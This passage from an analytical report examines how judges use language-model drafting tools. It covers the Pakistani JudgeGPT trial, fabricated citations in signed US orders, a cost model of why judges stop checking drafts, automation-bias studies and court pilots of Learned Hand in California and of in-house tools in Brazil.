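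To measure quality, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5-mini, compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42 percent for the control group, a difference that was borderline statistically significant. Two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the same pairs without knowing which opinion came first. They agreed with the model about 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73 percent).

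Neither the lawyers nor the model compared the opinions with the case files, so they could assess clarity and legal reasoning but not whether the judge had the facts right. An opinion that wrongly says the boiler customer never paid her $500 can still be clear and persuasive. A model may also prefer prose that resembles its own. The study also counted references to statutes and precedents, but that count would include false references.

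Testing correctness would require independent judges to decide a random sample of the same cases from the full files, without seeing the drafts. These judges would sometimes disagree with each other, so the researchers would need to check whether the judges disagreed more often with rulings that a model had helped to write.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

Judges used nearly 60 percent of their prompts to ask for information about law, procedure or legal concepts, according to the platform's logs. In about a fifth, they had already reached a conclusion and wanted the model to write, edit or format the text.

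Another fifth delegated the substance of the decision. Judges asked the model who should win, or gave it little more than the facts and asked for reasons or a whole order. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

Some Pakistani judges asked the tool to decide, even though they are just as accountable for their rulings and the researchers had told them to verify its answers. This counts against Liu and Li's prediction that judges will always make the initial decision.

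The logs do not record what the judges did with the answers, so a fifth of prompts does not imply a fifth of decisions. One judge might ask who should win to test a decision she has already made, while another might ask for general information and copy it into a ruling without checking it.

Targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving text and summarizing, and less for open-ended legal questions, where false answers are more likely and harder to check. They also seem to have become more likely to decide first and then ask the model to carry out the decision. A court that wants its judges to work in this order may be able to train them to do so.

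### US federal judges

Few American judges appear to use language models for drafting. In the Northwestern University survey, only 1.8 percent of the 112 judges who replied, or about two, said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. In response to another question, 2.7 percent said they used it to edit such documents. Legal research was far more common, at 30 percent, LawSites reports.

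In the survey, 1.8 percent of judges said they used AI to "make decisions" and 4.5 percent said they used it to "inform decisions." The real figures could be higher, because judges may be reluctant to admit such use even in a confidential survey. They may also not know what their staff do. One wrote, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI."

About a fifth of judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, a third permitted or encouraged it, and a quarter had no official policy. Nearly half said their court administration had provided no training.

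Research done with an AI tool can influence a ruling even when the judge writes every word. If the tool leaves out the precedent that favors the customer, the judge may write a careful opinion based on the wrong law. The low figure for drafting therefore does not mean AI has little effect on rulings in the other chambers.

### False citations in signed orders

A language model can invent a case because it writes citations the way it writes everything else, by producing text that fits the context. One judge in the survey said her law clerk had finished a memo and then tested an AI tool by asking it to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake. Another judge said she would have to seriously consider resigning if she had published an opinion with such citations.

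In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. A defense lawyer listed the errors in a letter to the court, and Neals withdrew the opinion in July. He later told Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research against the rules of his chambers.

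Also in July, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Lawyers for the state pointed this out, and he replaced the order. Wingate told Grassley that a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft, and that the court had published it before the usual review.

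A Georgia trial judge refused to reopen a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, in an order that relied on two nonexistent decisions. The husband's lawyer appears to have prepared the order, including the false citations, for the judge to sign, much as the state did in the Hamm case. The wife pointed out the fake decisions on appeal, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order. It also fined the husband's lawyer $2,500 after finding more fake cases in the brief she filed on appeal. The court suspected that she had used generative AI but did not establish that she had.

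In October 2025, an appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut reviewing a criminal conviction found a sentence in the trial judge's ruling that a chatbot had evidently addressed to its user. The sentence introduced a revised section of the judgment, without citations and ready to copy and paste. The appeal judges could not tell how much of the reasoning was the trial judge's own, so they annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

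In the three American cases, the opposing side caught the errors after the judge had signed. They had a strong reason to check the order, and a nonexistent case or quotation is easy to expose by looking it up. A losing party without a lawyer might not know how to do this. Proving that a draft left out important evidence is harder still, since the ruling may cite only genuine cases and the court's records may not show what the judge read before signing.

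## Why judges may stop checking

A judge who checks a draft ruling against the case file loses much of the time the draft was supposed to save. This trade-off creates convenience pressure, which can affect even a conscientious judge.

### A simple model of checking

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A judge receives a draft ruling and either checks it against the file or signs it as it stands. The draft is wrong with probability *p*. A check takes *t* minutes and finds an existing error with probability *d*. If the judge signs a wrong ruling, she loses the equivalent of *L* minutes, which includes the time she spends redoing the case after an appeal and the time she would give up to avoid the embarrassment.

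If she signs without checking, her expected loss is *pL*. If she checks, she spends *t* minutes and still misses some errors, so her expected loss is *t* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking therefore pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *t*.

Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and finds 70 percent of errors, and the judge loses 400 minutes to each uncaught error. The court then replaces its drafting tool with one that makes half as many errors.

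| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that are wrong | 10% | 5% |
| Expected benefit of a check | 28 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Cost of a check | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| What the judge does | Checks | Signs |
| Wrong rulings per 1,000 | 30 | 50 |

The new tool makes half as many errors as the old one, but the court issues two-thirds more wrong rulings with it. The judge caught 70 of every 100 errors the old tool made, but she catches none of the new tool's errors because checking is no longer worth her time. She stops checking when the tool's error rate, *p*, falls below *t*/(*dL*), which is about 7.1 percent here. Without her checks, the new tool leads to fewer wrong rulings than the old tool did with them only if its error rate is below 3 percent.

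The judge also saves 20 minutes per case, or about 333 hours over 1,000 rulings. If she spends those hours on disputed cases that need a hearing, the court as a whole might do better despite the extra errors.

But her calculation leaves out most of the harm to other people. If the boiler customer wrongly has to pay $1,800 and never appeals, the judge loses nothing. Suppose a wrong ruling does harm equivalent to 2,000 lost minutes across everyone involved. Checking would then be worthwhile whenever the error rate is above about 1.4 percent, but the judge stops checking once the rate falls below 7.1 percent.

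Public opinion may do little to raise *L*. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation removed that gap, even when the human barely scrutinized it, though in some groups the gap only narrowed. A court could therefore keep much of the public's approval while its judges checked very little.

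### When the result fails

In the model, the judge knows how often drafts are wrong, every check takes the same time, every error is equally bad for her, and checking never introduces new errors. She also has only two options. Changing some of these assumptions removes the paradox.

Suppose she can also do a five-minute check that finds 40 percent of errors. With the old tool, the quick check saves an expected 16 minutes, for a net gain of 11 minutes, compared with 8 for the full check. She chooses the quick check, and 6 percent of rulings are wrong. With the new tool, she still does the quick check because it saves an expected 8 minutes and takes 5, so the better tool now reduces the share of wrong rulings to 3 percent.

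The same can happen if she knows where the errors are likely to be. Suppose the new tool is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and 80 percent of those errors are in the 20 percent of files that contain handwritten documents. Drafts in those files are wrong 20 percent of the time, so she checks them and signs the rest without checking. About 2.2 percent of all rulings are then wrong, which is fewer than with the old tool, and she spends an average of four minutes per case.

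Software can also make checking faster. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with court attorneys and judges to design an assistant for reviewing debt claims that the defendant has not answered. The assistant cites sources for its findings. For legal requirements that called for extensive document searches, it reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62 percent and their time by up to 34 percent. If the judge in the model saved 34 percent of her time, a check would take 13.2 minutes. That is less than its expected benefit of 14 minutes with the new tool, so checking would still be worthwhile, and only 1.5 percent of rulings would be wrong.

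Worledge and colleagues also found that courts make errors without software. They audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted default judgment. Four percent had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award, and 32 percent had errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment.

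Another difficulty with the model is that nobody can observe *L*, so one could explain almost any behavior by choosing a suitable value. For example, a judge who checks every draft because she swore an oath to decide cases herself would be assigned a very high *L*. The model is more useful for predicting how judges' behavior changes. If it is right, judges should check less as they come to see a tool as more accurate, and more as checking gets faster. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice to physicians, starts from the first prediction, that highly accurate answers can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors, but cites earlier work for it.

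### Accepting errors that are easy to see

People also follow a machine when the correct answer is in front of them, so the time checking takes does not explain every failure to check. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested this tendency with 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a target centered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

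The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. Psychologists call it an omission error when a person overlooks a problem that the machine has not pointed out. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and 23 percent followed all six. These were commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice.

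In the boiler case, the judge would make an omission error if the draft never mentioned the $500 and she didn't notice. She would make a commission error if she accepted a draft that contradicted the receipt in front of her.

The students estimated that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so overconfidence in it does not explain their mistakes. Checking required only a glance at another part of the screen, although the joystick task demanded constant attention. The students also had little to lose, so the experiment may overstate how often a judge would make such mistakes.

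Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that these results should cause alarm about cockpit design. But students did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 without it. Courts could likewise make fewer errors in total but more of the kind that a person working alone would have caught.

Laboratory research suggests that people may follow wrong advice because they stop looking at the other evidence, look at it but give it too little weight, or look at it without taking it in. A log showing that a judge opened the receipt would rule out only the first of these reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for the general risk of automation bias.

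### Trials with planted errors

The closest recent evidence on language models comes from medicine, where researchers can write fictional cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

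According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT. Physicians given recommendations that contained errors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only in the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points.

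Automation bias may not explain all of that difference. The comparison group received error-free advice in all six cases, while the other group received it in only three. A physician who recognized and ignored a wrong recommendation might still have scored lower because she had no good advice on that case. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a third group with no advice.

Other trials compare doctors with and without AI assistance. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of medical second opinions, summarizes several, including a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues. In that study, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of the recommendation did not eliminate the effect. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40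 clinicians examined knee scans. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

No published trial appears to have given judges or practicing lawyers deliberately wrong advice from a language model. Mehmood and colleagues gave no group of Pakistani judges planted errors, so their trial could not measure whether the judges would have caught them.

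The nearest study, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, is an experiment by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz with about 100 upper-level law students. Those who used AI to synthesize legal materials did that task 50 to 70 percent better than the others. They also did better on the next task, a legal analysis that everybody completed without AI. Finally, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak drafts often improved, but some students who had written strong drafts accepted changes that made their work worse. The experiment included no planted errors, but this result suggests that people with legal training can also give up a correct answer for a worse one.

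### How a draft can influence a judge who checks it

A judge who does open the file may still read it with the draft in mind. People's estimates tend to shift toward the first number or position they see, an effect called anchoring. In a dispute over a boiler, a judge who starts with a draft awarding $1,800 might reduce it to $1,500 for the defective repair, when she might have awarded $1,000 if she had started from the file.

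Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several controlled experiments that found anchoring among jurors and professional judges, including experiments by Englich and colleagues (2006) and Rachlinski and colleagues (2015). In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge, cites a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and other biases affected decisions in ways that could produce errors. She also cites a later study in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. None of these anchors came from a language model. A model's draft might have a stronger effect, because it gives reasons for its number, or a weaker one, because the judge knows where it came from.

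In the model, anchoring lowers *d*, the chance that a check finds an error. If *d* falls from 70 to 45 percent, the expected benefit of checking the old tool's drafts falls from 28 minutes to 18. Checking is then no longer worthwhile, even though one draft in ten is wrong.

Judges also take shortcuts without software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research from 1975 in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when they set bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with just two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of participants. A judge who has always relied on a single recommendation could easily treat a machine's recommendation the same way.

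### Distrust and selective use

People can also trust software too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, cites several studies in which people penalized algorithms more than humans for the same kinds of mistakes. Laboratory research on automated aids has also found that a failure affects people's behavior more than a run of correct answers does. One invented citation might therefore make a judge check every draft for months, including those from an accurate tool.

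Several experiments found that advice changed few decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a 2019 study, people predicting reoffending changed their answers in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across an important cutoff to agree with the AI 67 times. However, 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, while 29 did the opposite.

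Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found no general automation bias, but they did find that people may follow algorithmic advice selectively, when it fits stereotypes they already hold. A judge who does this might override the software often and still fail to correct its errors about people she already distrusts.

These findings fit the field evidence that judges often override risk scores, but that evidence may have little bearing on draft rulings. A bail judge who has heard both lawyers can compare "release" with her own view in seconds. A judge who doubts a ten-page draft has to go back to the file, and if she rejects its conclusion, she may have to write the ruling herself. The model therefore predicts that judges will check drafts less often than recommendations, even if they trust both equally. No study has yet compared the two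 directly.

### When disagreeing takes more work

The design of a system can also make accepting its output easier than rejecting it. The UK Home Office drew criticism for an immigration tool that required officials to explain in writing why they rejected a suggestion, but not why they accepted one. A manager might later question the explanation.

Some Chinese courts use software that alerts a judge when a sentence departs from those in similar cases. An alert can help her catch a mistake, such as typing 36 months when she means 26. But she may also have a good reason for an unusual sentence that the software does not take into account, for example that the defendant has repaid his victim. She then has to defend a correct decision or change it to make the alert go away. If she gives a typical sentence to someone who deserves an unusual one, no alert appears.

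The effect of such a rule depends on how much work it creates. Suppose rejecting a draft takes *r* extra minutes of explanation, while accepting it takes none. Each error the judge finds now saves her *L* − *r* minutes instead of *L*, so checking pays when

*p* × *d* × (*L* − *r*) > *t*.

With the old tool, a five-minute note barely reduces the expected benefit of a check, from 28 minutes to 27.65. But if the judge has to spend two hours writing a report and answering a senior colleague's questions, the benefit falls to 19.6 minutes, and she stops checking because finding an error now creates too much work.

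One can reasonably argue that judges should have to explain overrides. In the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, overrides increased misconduct on average, and having to explain them might have discouraged the worst ones. But the same rule could also discourage good overrides, and people may find ways to avoid it.

Pretrial officers in Virginia calculate risk scores and pass recommendations to judges. If they override the system's recommendation, they must give the court a written justification. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services in the United States, 48 of them in Virginia. Many acknowledged that they had also changed the inputs or outputs informally, sometimes without leaving a digital trace. For example, the score depends partly on whether a defendant has a job, and officers have some freedom to decide what counts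 as one. An officer who thinks a score is too harsh can interpret that question generously instead of writing a justification. The records would then show that the officer agreed with the system, even though the officer had overruled it.

Officers told Riley they suspected that some jail staff avoided the effort of arranging interviews by falsely reporting that defendants had declined them. A defendant who isn't interviewed gets no score, and a judge may take the missing score as a sign that the defendant refused to cooperate.

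### Warnings and responsibility

Telling people to be careful is the simplest remedy, but its results are mixed. Scientific American describes a study in which researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. The students became much more likely to verify its summaries but not its math. Some said they already trusted AI to do math, and some mentioned the time limit.

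Reminding people that they are responsible has not worked reliably either. In a hiring study described by BrainFacts, telling users that the final decision was theirs did not help. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used an automated aid checked it more and made fewer errors. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots accountable in an experiment, performance did not change significantly. Only the pilots who already felt accountable did better. People who feel responsible may be more careful in general, in which case a notice saying "the judge remains responsible for this decision" would achieve little.

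### Making errors easier to notice

Another approach is to show people which outputs to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI and, again, errors in three of six recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average assessment of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. In a court, the light might also stay green when all the models make the same error.

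Citations may make people more likely to accept a model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When physicians thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice that differed from their own view 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent otherwise. But they also resisted wrong advice less often, 35 percent of the time instead of 92. The researchers did not randomize whether physicians saw support in a source, and physicians may have been readier to see it if they already found the answer plausible.

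The Los Angeles assistant had better results with citations, perhaps because its users had a narrower task. A reviewer can open a page and see whether a contract contains a required date, but it is much harder to tell whether a precedent supports a conclusion about defective repairs. This fits broader research on AI-assisted decisions, cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which found that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when verifying an answer is easy compared with working it out alone.

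### Deciding before seeing the output

A court could withhold the draft until the judge has recorded a provisional decision, which would formalize the sequence in Shenzhen, where the judge decides first. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Deciding first should weaken the draft's anchoring effect on a judge, because she forms her view from the file.

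A judge who makes her own estimate before seeing the AI's can still be misled by bad advice. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all made their own estimates first, and the AI still led them from a right answer to a wrong one in about 7 percent of assessments. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

Deciding first can also make people rely too little on an aid. In laboratory experiments, people who had already committed to an answer sometimes ignored an aid when they would have done better to follow it. Dominguez Braswell proposes that software record a judge's tentative view after a first pass through the case and show it again later, so that the judge can ask whether the analysis has tested that view or only confirmed it. She warns that a poorly designed system could harden the judge's first instinct. She also wants courts to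 protect these records like a judge's private notes, since they could reveal how the judge deliberates.

Whether AI gives the first or second opinion may matter less than this debate suggests. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that compared the two orders. Doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources in both cases.

The greatest practical obstacle is lack of time. The judge has to read the file to reach a real provisional decision, so the tool saves her only the time spent writing. If she has forty other files waiting, she may glance at the claim form, enter "for the plaintiff" and unlock the draft. The court could discourage this by asking her to name the most important fact and the document that proves it, which she can do only if she has opened the file.

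### Planting errors

A court could also test its judges by occasionally giving them a draft with a deliberate error, provided it used closed files or made sure someone removed the error before any order took effect.

In the model, planted errors make checking worthwhile again. Suppose the new tool gets 5 percent of drafts wrong and the court plants errors in another 3 percent. If missing a planted error is as bad for the judge as missing a real one, the expected benefit of a check is 0.08 × 0.7 × 400, or 22.4 minutes. A check takes only 20 minutes, so she checks every draft, and the share of real rulings that are wrong falls from 5 percent to 1.5 percent.

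The court would also learn how many errors its judges catch, which it can't learn from agreement rates. But planting errors helps only if judges can't recognize the tests. If every planted error is a wrong name or an impossible date, judges will learn to look for those and may still miss an omitted receipt. Judges who keep finding planted errors may also come to distrust an accurate tool. And missing a test must have consequences for the judge, which raises the question of who may discipline an independent judge for missing one.

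The medical trials show that planted errors can measure over-reliance, but not that planting them makes professionals more careful over months of ordinary work.

### Equal effort for accepting and rejecting

A court could instead require the same explanation whether a judge accepts the output or rejects it. If accepting takes *a* minutes of explanation and rejecting takes *r*, checking pays when

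*p* × *d* × (*L* − *r* + *a*) > *t*.

When the efforts *a* and *r* are equal, they cancel out and the original condition returns. Finding an error no longer creates extra work, but the judge has no new reason to check, so one who would have signed without checking in the original model still does so.

Requiring an explanation could do more if the judge had to do part of the check to write it. For example, she might have to identify the evidence that supports the draft's main finding and the strongest evidence against it. She would then have to open the file even if she meant to accept the draft, and finishing the check would take less additional time. If accepting and rejecting a draft are to take equal effort, she also should not have to write a new ruling from scratch when she rejects one. She could request a second draft for the opposite outcome, although that would make it just as easy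 to sign a wrong ruling for the other side.

A language model can write these explanations too. If the judge pastes in a paragraph saying that she has reviewed the receipt and found it unconvincing, the record will look complete even though all she did was copy the paragraph.

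## How a court comes to depend on its tools

A judge who has stopped checking drafts can decide to start again, but a court has less freedom to do so once it has set its staffing and deadlines around the speed a tool allows.

A court would come to depend on a tool in steps. First, a court with a backlog tries the tool on low-stakes cases, and its judges resolve more of them. Managers then plan staffing and targets around the higher output and extend the tool to more serious cases, until the court no longer has the staff or skills to work without it. The backlogs and pilot projects are well documented, as are some gains in output and some expansion to more serious cases. The changes to staffing and the loss of skill are still predictions.

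A hypothetical court shows why staffing matters most. It receives 5,000 cases a year, and each of its ten judges resolves 500. A drafting tool then raises each judge's output to 625 cases a year.

| | Judges | Cases resolved | Yearly change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 5,000 | 0 |
| With the tool | 10 | 6,250 | −1,250 |
| Two judges retire and the court does not replace them | 8 | 5,000 | 0 |
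| The court gives up the tool | 8 | 4,000 | +1,000 |

While the court has ten judges, it can drop the tool and be no worse off than when it started. After two judges retire, dropping the tool adds 1,000 cases a year to the backlog until the court hires again.

The 25 percent gain in this example is well above the 6.3 percent that Mehmood and colleagues estimated for a typical Pakistani district, where only some of the judges had trained with JudgeGPT. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, they also estimated that the program saved about $38.50 for every dollar spent, based on the cost of hiring enough extra judges to produce the same output. Dawn's *Study finds AI use in trial courts results in over 6pc more* notes that the researchers did not study AI as a replacement for judges, but a finance ministry could easily read the estimate as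 a reason not to hire judges.

No court appears to have reduced its number of judges or raised its targets because of a drafting tool. But a court that has announced 744 cases per judge, as Shenzhen's has, may find it hard to justify going back to 495.

### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, has nearly 600 judicial officers and receives about 1.2 million cases a year, or roughly 2,000 per officer. In February 2026 it began testing software from a company called Learned Hand. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, is a former federal law clerk. He recalled cases that sat on his desk for nearly a year because he never had five spare hours to read the motions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*.

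A judge or research attorney uploads the case file. The software organizes the record, researches the law, analyzes the motion and writes a memo or a tentative ruling, which is a provisional decision that a judge can change after hearing the parties. It runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and can use samples of a judge's writing. The software's statements link to documents in the file, and its "Deep Verify" process checks each sentence of a draft order against its sources. This should catch invented cases, but it may not reveal that a draft omits a receipt.

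The Los Angeles contract is worth about $314,000 and runs into early 2027. Six civil judges and their research attorneys are testing the tool. Riverside County's court has a $10,000 agreement, and seven civil and probate attorneys there use the tool mainly to draft research memos, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). Riverside's chief executive, Jason Galkin, said the court does not use it for tentative rulings.

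Los Angeles officials said at the launch that judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling. In May, a spokesperson told CalMatters that the court was testing the tool only on motions that judges had already decided, and that it was "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into use. The contract also allows tests on live cases. Both courts refused to say whether litigants knew about the testing.

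Using decided motions is safer because a bad draft cannot hurt anyone. It also lets the court measure accuracy by comparing each draft with the file and the judge's actual ruling.

The court says it reviews the tool every quarter and holds it to the same standards of research, analysis and writing as its law clerks and research attorneys, but it has not described its criteria in detail. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by May, and no independent evaluation appears to have come out since. Klapper accepts that his software may be biased but argues that, unlike a human, it can be tested. That is an advantage, but the public gains little from it until somebody publishes the results.

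### Plans for criminal cases

The Los Angeles contract includes a roadmap for testing the tool in family, probate and criminal cases, including criminal motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, told CalMatters that these were "two incredibly important motions" and that an error could wrongly send someone to prison or let someone off. He is less worried about civil motions that repeat the same case law, where he thinks AI could save judges time.

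Judges also objected to using the tool for petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. At a lunch in March, the two judges who lead the court's criminal branch said the tool could one day help with these petitions. According to one judge who was there, it would generate a tentative decision on whether to deny a petition or let it proceed. That judge feared that colleagues would "get stuck to that initial analysis" and that the process would stop treating people as individuals. A second judge said they would not trust the tool even to summarize such a petition.

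Klapper and the court's executive officer, David Slayton, denied any plans to use the tool this way. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said no such work had begun. Klapper said the company would first have to build a special module with the court and test it for bias. Slayton said the tool would stay in the civil division until the court had found it effective there.

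Emails from Riverside show how the pressure to expand can arise. Klapper proposed to start with a common civil motion and "expand quickly" if the tool did well. He asked the court to list the work "that generate[s] the most pain," such as the Racial Justice Act. The court named laborious civil motions, such as disputes over evidence and attorney fees. It also suggested the criminal cases with the largest paper records, such as death penalty appeals known as habeas petitions. Galkin later said nobody knew whether the court would expand its use of the tool.

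A court can decide what to automate first by risk, starting with low-stakes cases, or by workload, starting with the cases that take the most time. The most time-consuming cases are often the most serious, so choosing by workload can lead a court to automate the cases where an error would do the most harm.

Some courts already use such tools beyond ordinary civil disputes. The Michigan Supreme Court began using Learned Hand in the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal in both civil and criminal cases. Sabra writes in *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* that Shenzhen's system started with civil and commercial cases in June 2024, and that its developers planned to add administrative and criminal cases by 2025. China Daily's later figures include administrative cases, so the system has expanded to at least those.

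The people who will rely on a tool may not know how widely it is meant to be used. Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Los Angeles court's technology committee, learned only recently that the tool might be used beyond civil cases. She explained that ethical rules keep judges out of contract negotiations.

### A new owner

Learned Hand called itself the only AI company built exclusively for the judiciary. It has since been bought by Clio, which sells software to law firms and corporate legal departments (Law360, *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand*). Clio also hired Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, as general manager of its judiciary business (Arnold, 2026, *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*). She had left Michigan's top court before it began using Learned Hand's tool.

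The same company can now supply tools to both the lawyers who argue a motion and the judge who rules on it. Courts and lawyers have long shared legal research services, so this is not entirely new. Ehrlich describes a Westlaw product marketed as showing lawyers the same analysis of their briefs that judges can see. But besides finding cases, as a research service does, Learned Hand can propose who should win. A court that depended on it would have little power to object if a new owner changed the price or the underlying models.

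Courts could reduce this risk by testing models themselves. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure testing environment that the judiciary controls.

### Brazil's courts build their own tools

Brazil's judiciary has a heavier caseload and has gone further in building its own tools. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani assistant, reports about 83.8 million active cases across 91 courts in 2023. On average, a judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings every working day, in addition to issuing procedural orders.

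Several courts have responded with their own generative systems. In Rio de Janeiro, a tool called ASSIS drafts decisions from the case file and existing case law. The labor courts have ChatJT, which is meant to keep rulings in line with prevailing precedent. The Superior Court of Justice uses Logos to help draft rulings, and the Supreme Court uses MARIA to draft summaries and headnotes that the justices edit.

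Ferrari and colleagues argue that conditions in Brazil make AI "increasingly essential" to keep the court system going. Isabela Ferrari is a federal judge who helped write the national rules on AI in courts, so she knows the system from the inside. But their claim that the courts need AI does not show that the courts could no longer work without their tools.

Before the new national rules came out in March 2025, judges had started using ChatGPT and Claude, often through personal subscriptions, and some courts had begun building their own systems. The rules forbid judges to ask generative AI what they should decide but allow it to help with drafting. By then, a ban on drafting help would have taken away tools that judges already used. It seems common elsewhere, too, for people to start using AI before there are rules for it. In a UNESCO survey cited by Sabra, 44 percent of respondents had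 used AI tools for work, but only 9 percent said their organization had issued guidelines or provided training.

A court that builds its own tools has more control over prices and updates than one that buys them. But if it cuts staff because a tool does some of their work, it will depend on that tool as much as it would on a purchased one.

### Do AI-written filings add to the load?

AI might also increase the number of cases that courts receive. Klapper told the Los Angeles Times that ChatGPT is leading more people without lawyers to file civil cases, and that "the flood hasn't even started." This is plausible, since a chatbot can write a complaint in minutes for someone who could not afford a lawyer, but Klapper sells the proposed remedy, and the newspaper reports no figures to support his claim. Some of the cases people file this way will have merit, and courts should want to hear them.

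Brazil's caseload does not provide the missing evidence, because the causes Ferrari and colleagues give for it predate ChatGPT. The 1988 constitution guarantees broad access to the courts, nearly 30 percent of cases in 2021 received state-funded legal help, and only about 12 percent of cases settle. The country also has 1.4 million lawyers, or one for every 152 people.

The researcher Damien Charlotin has documented hundreds of cases around the world in which litigants, lawyers or judges made mistakes with AI, including nearly 90 in California since August 2024, CalMatters reports. Each false citation makes work for whoever has to look it up. But a count of mistakes cannot show whether AI has led people to file more cases.

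A rise in filings would not be enough to show this either. The economy could explain much of the recent growth in German payment-order cases, for example. A better test is whether, after chatbots became popular, filings by people without lawyers grew faster than filings by lawyers, and whether the difference was largest for claims that a chatbot can easily write.

If Klapper is right, a court could come to depend on a tool even if it kept all its judges. Suppose the court receives and resolves 100,000 cases a year, and a tool then raises its output by 6.3 percent, as in the Pakistani estimate. If filings grow by 8 percent, the backlog will rise by 1,700 cases a year with the tool and by 8,000 without it. The court would be unable to give up the tool, even though its backlog would still be growing.

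### Whether judges would lose their skills

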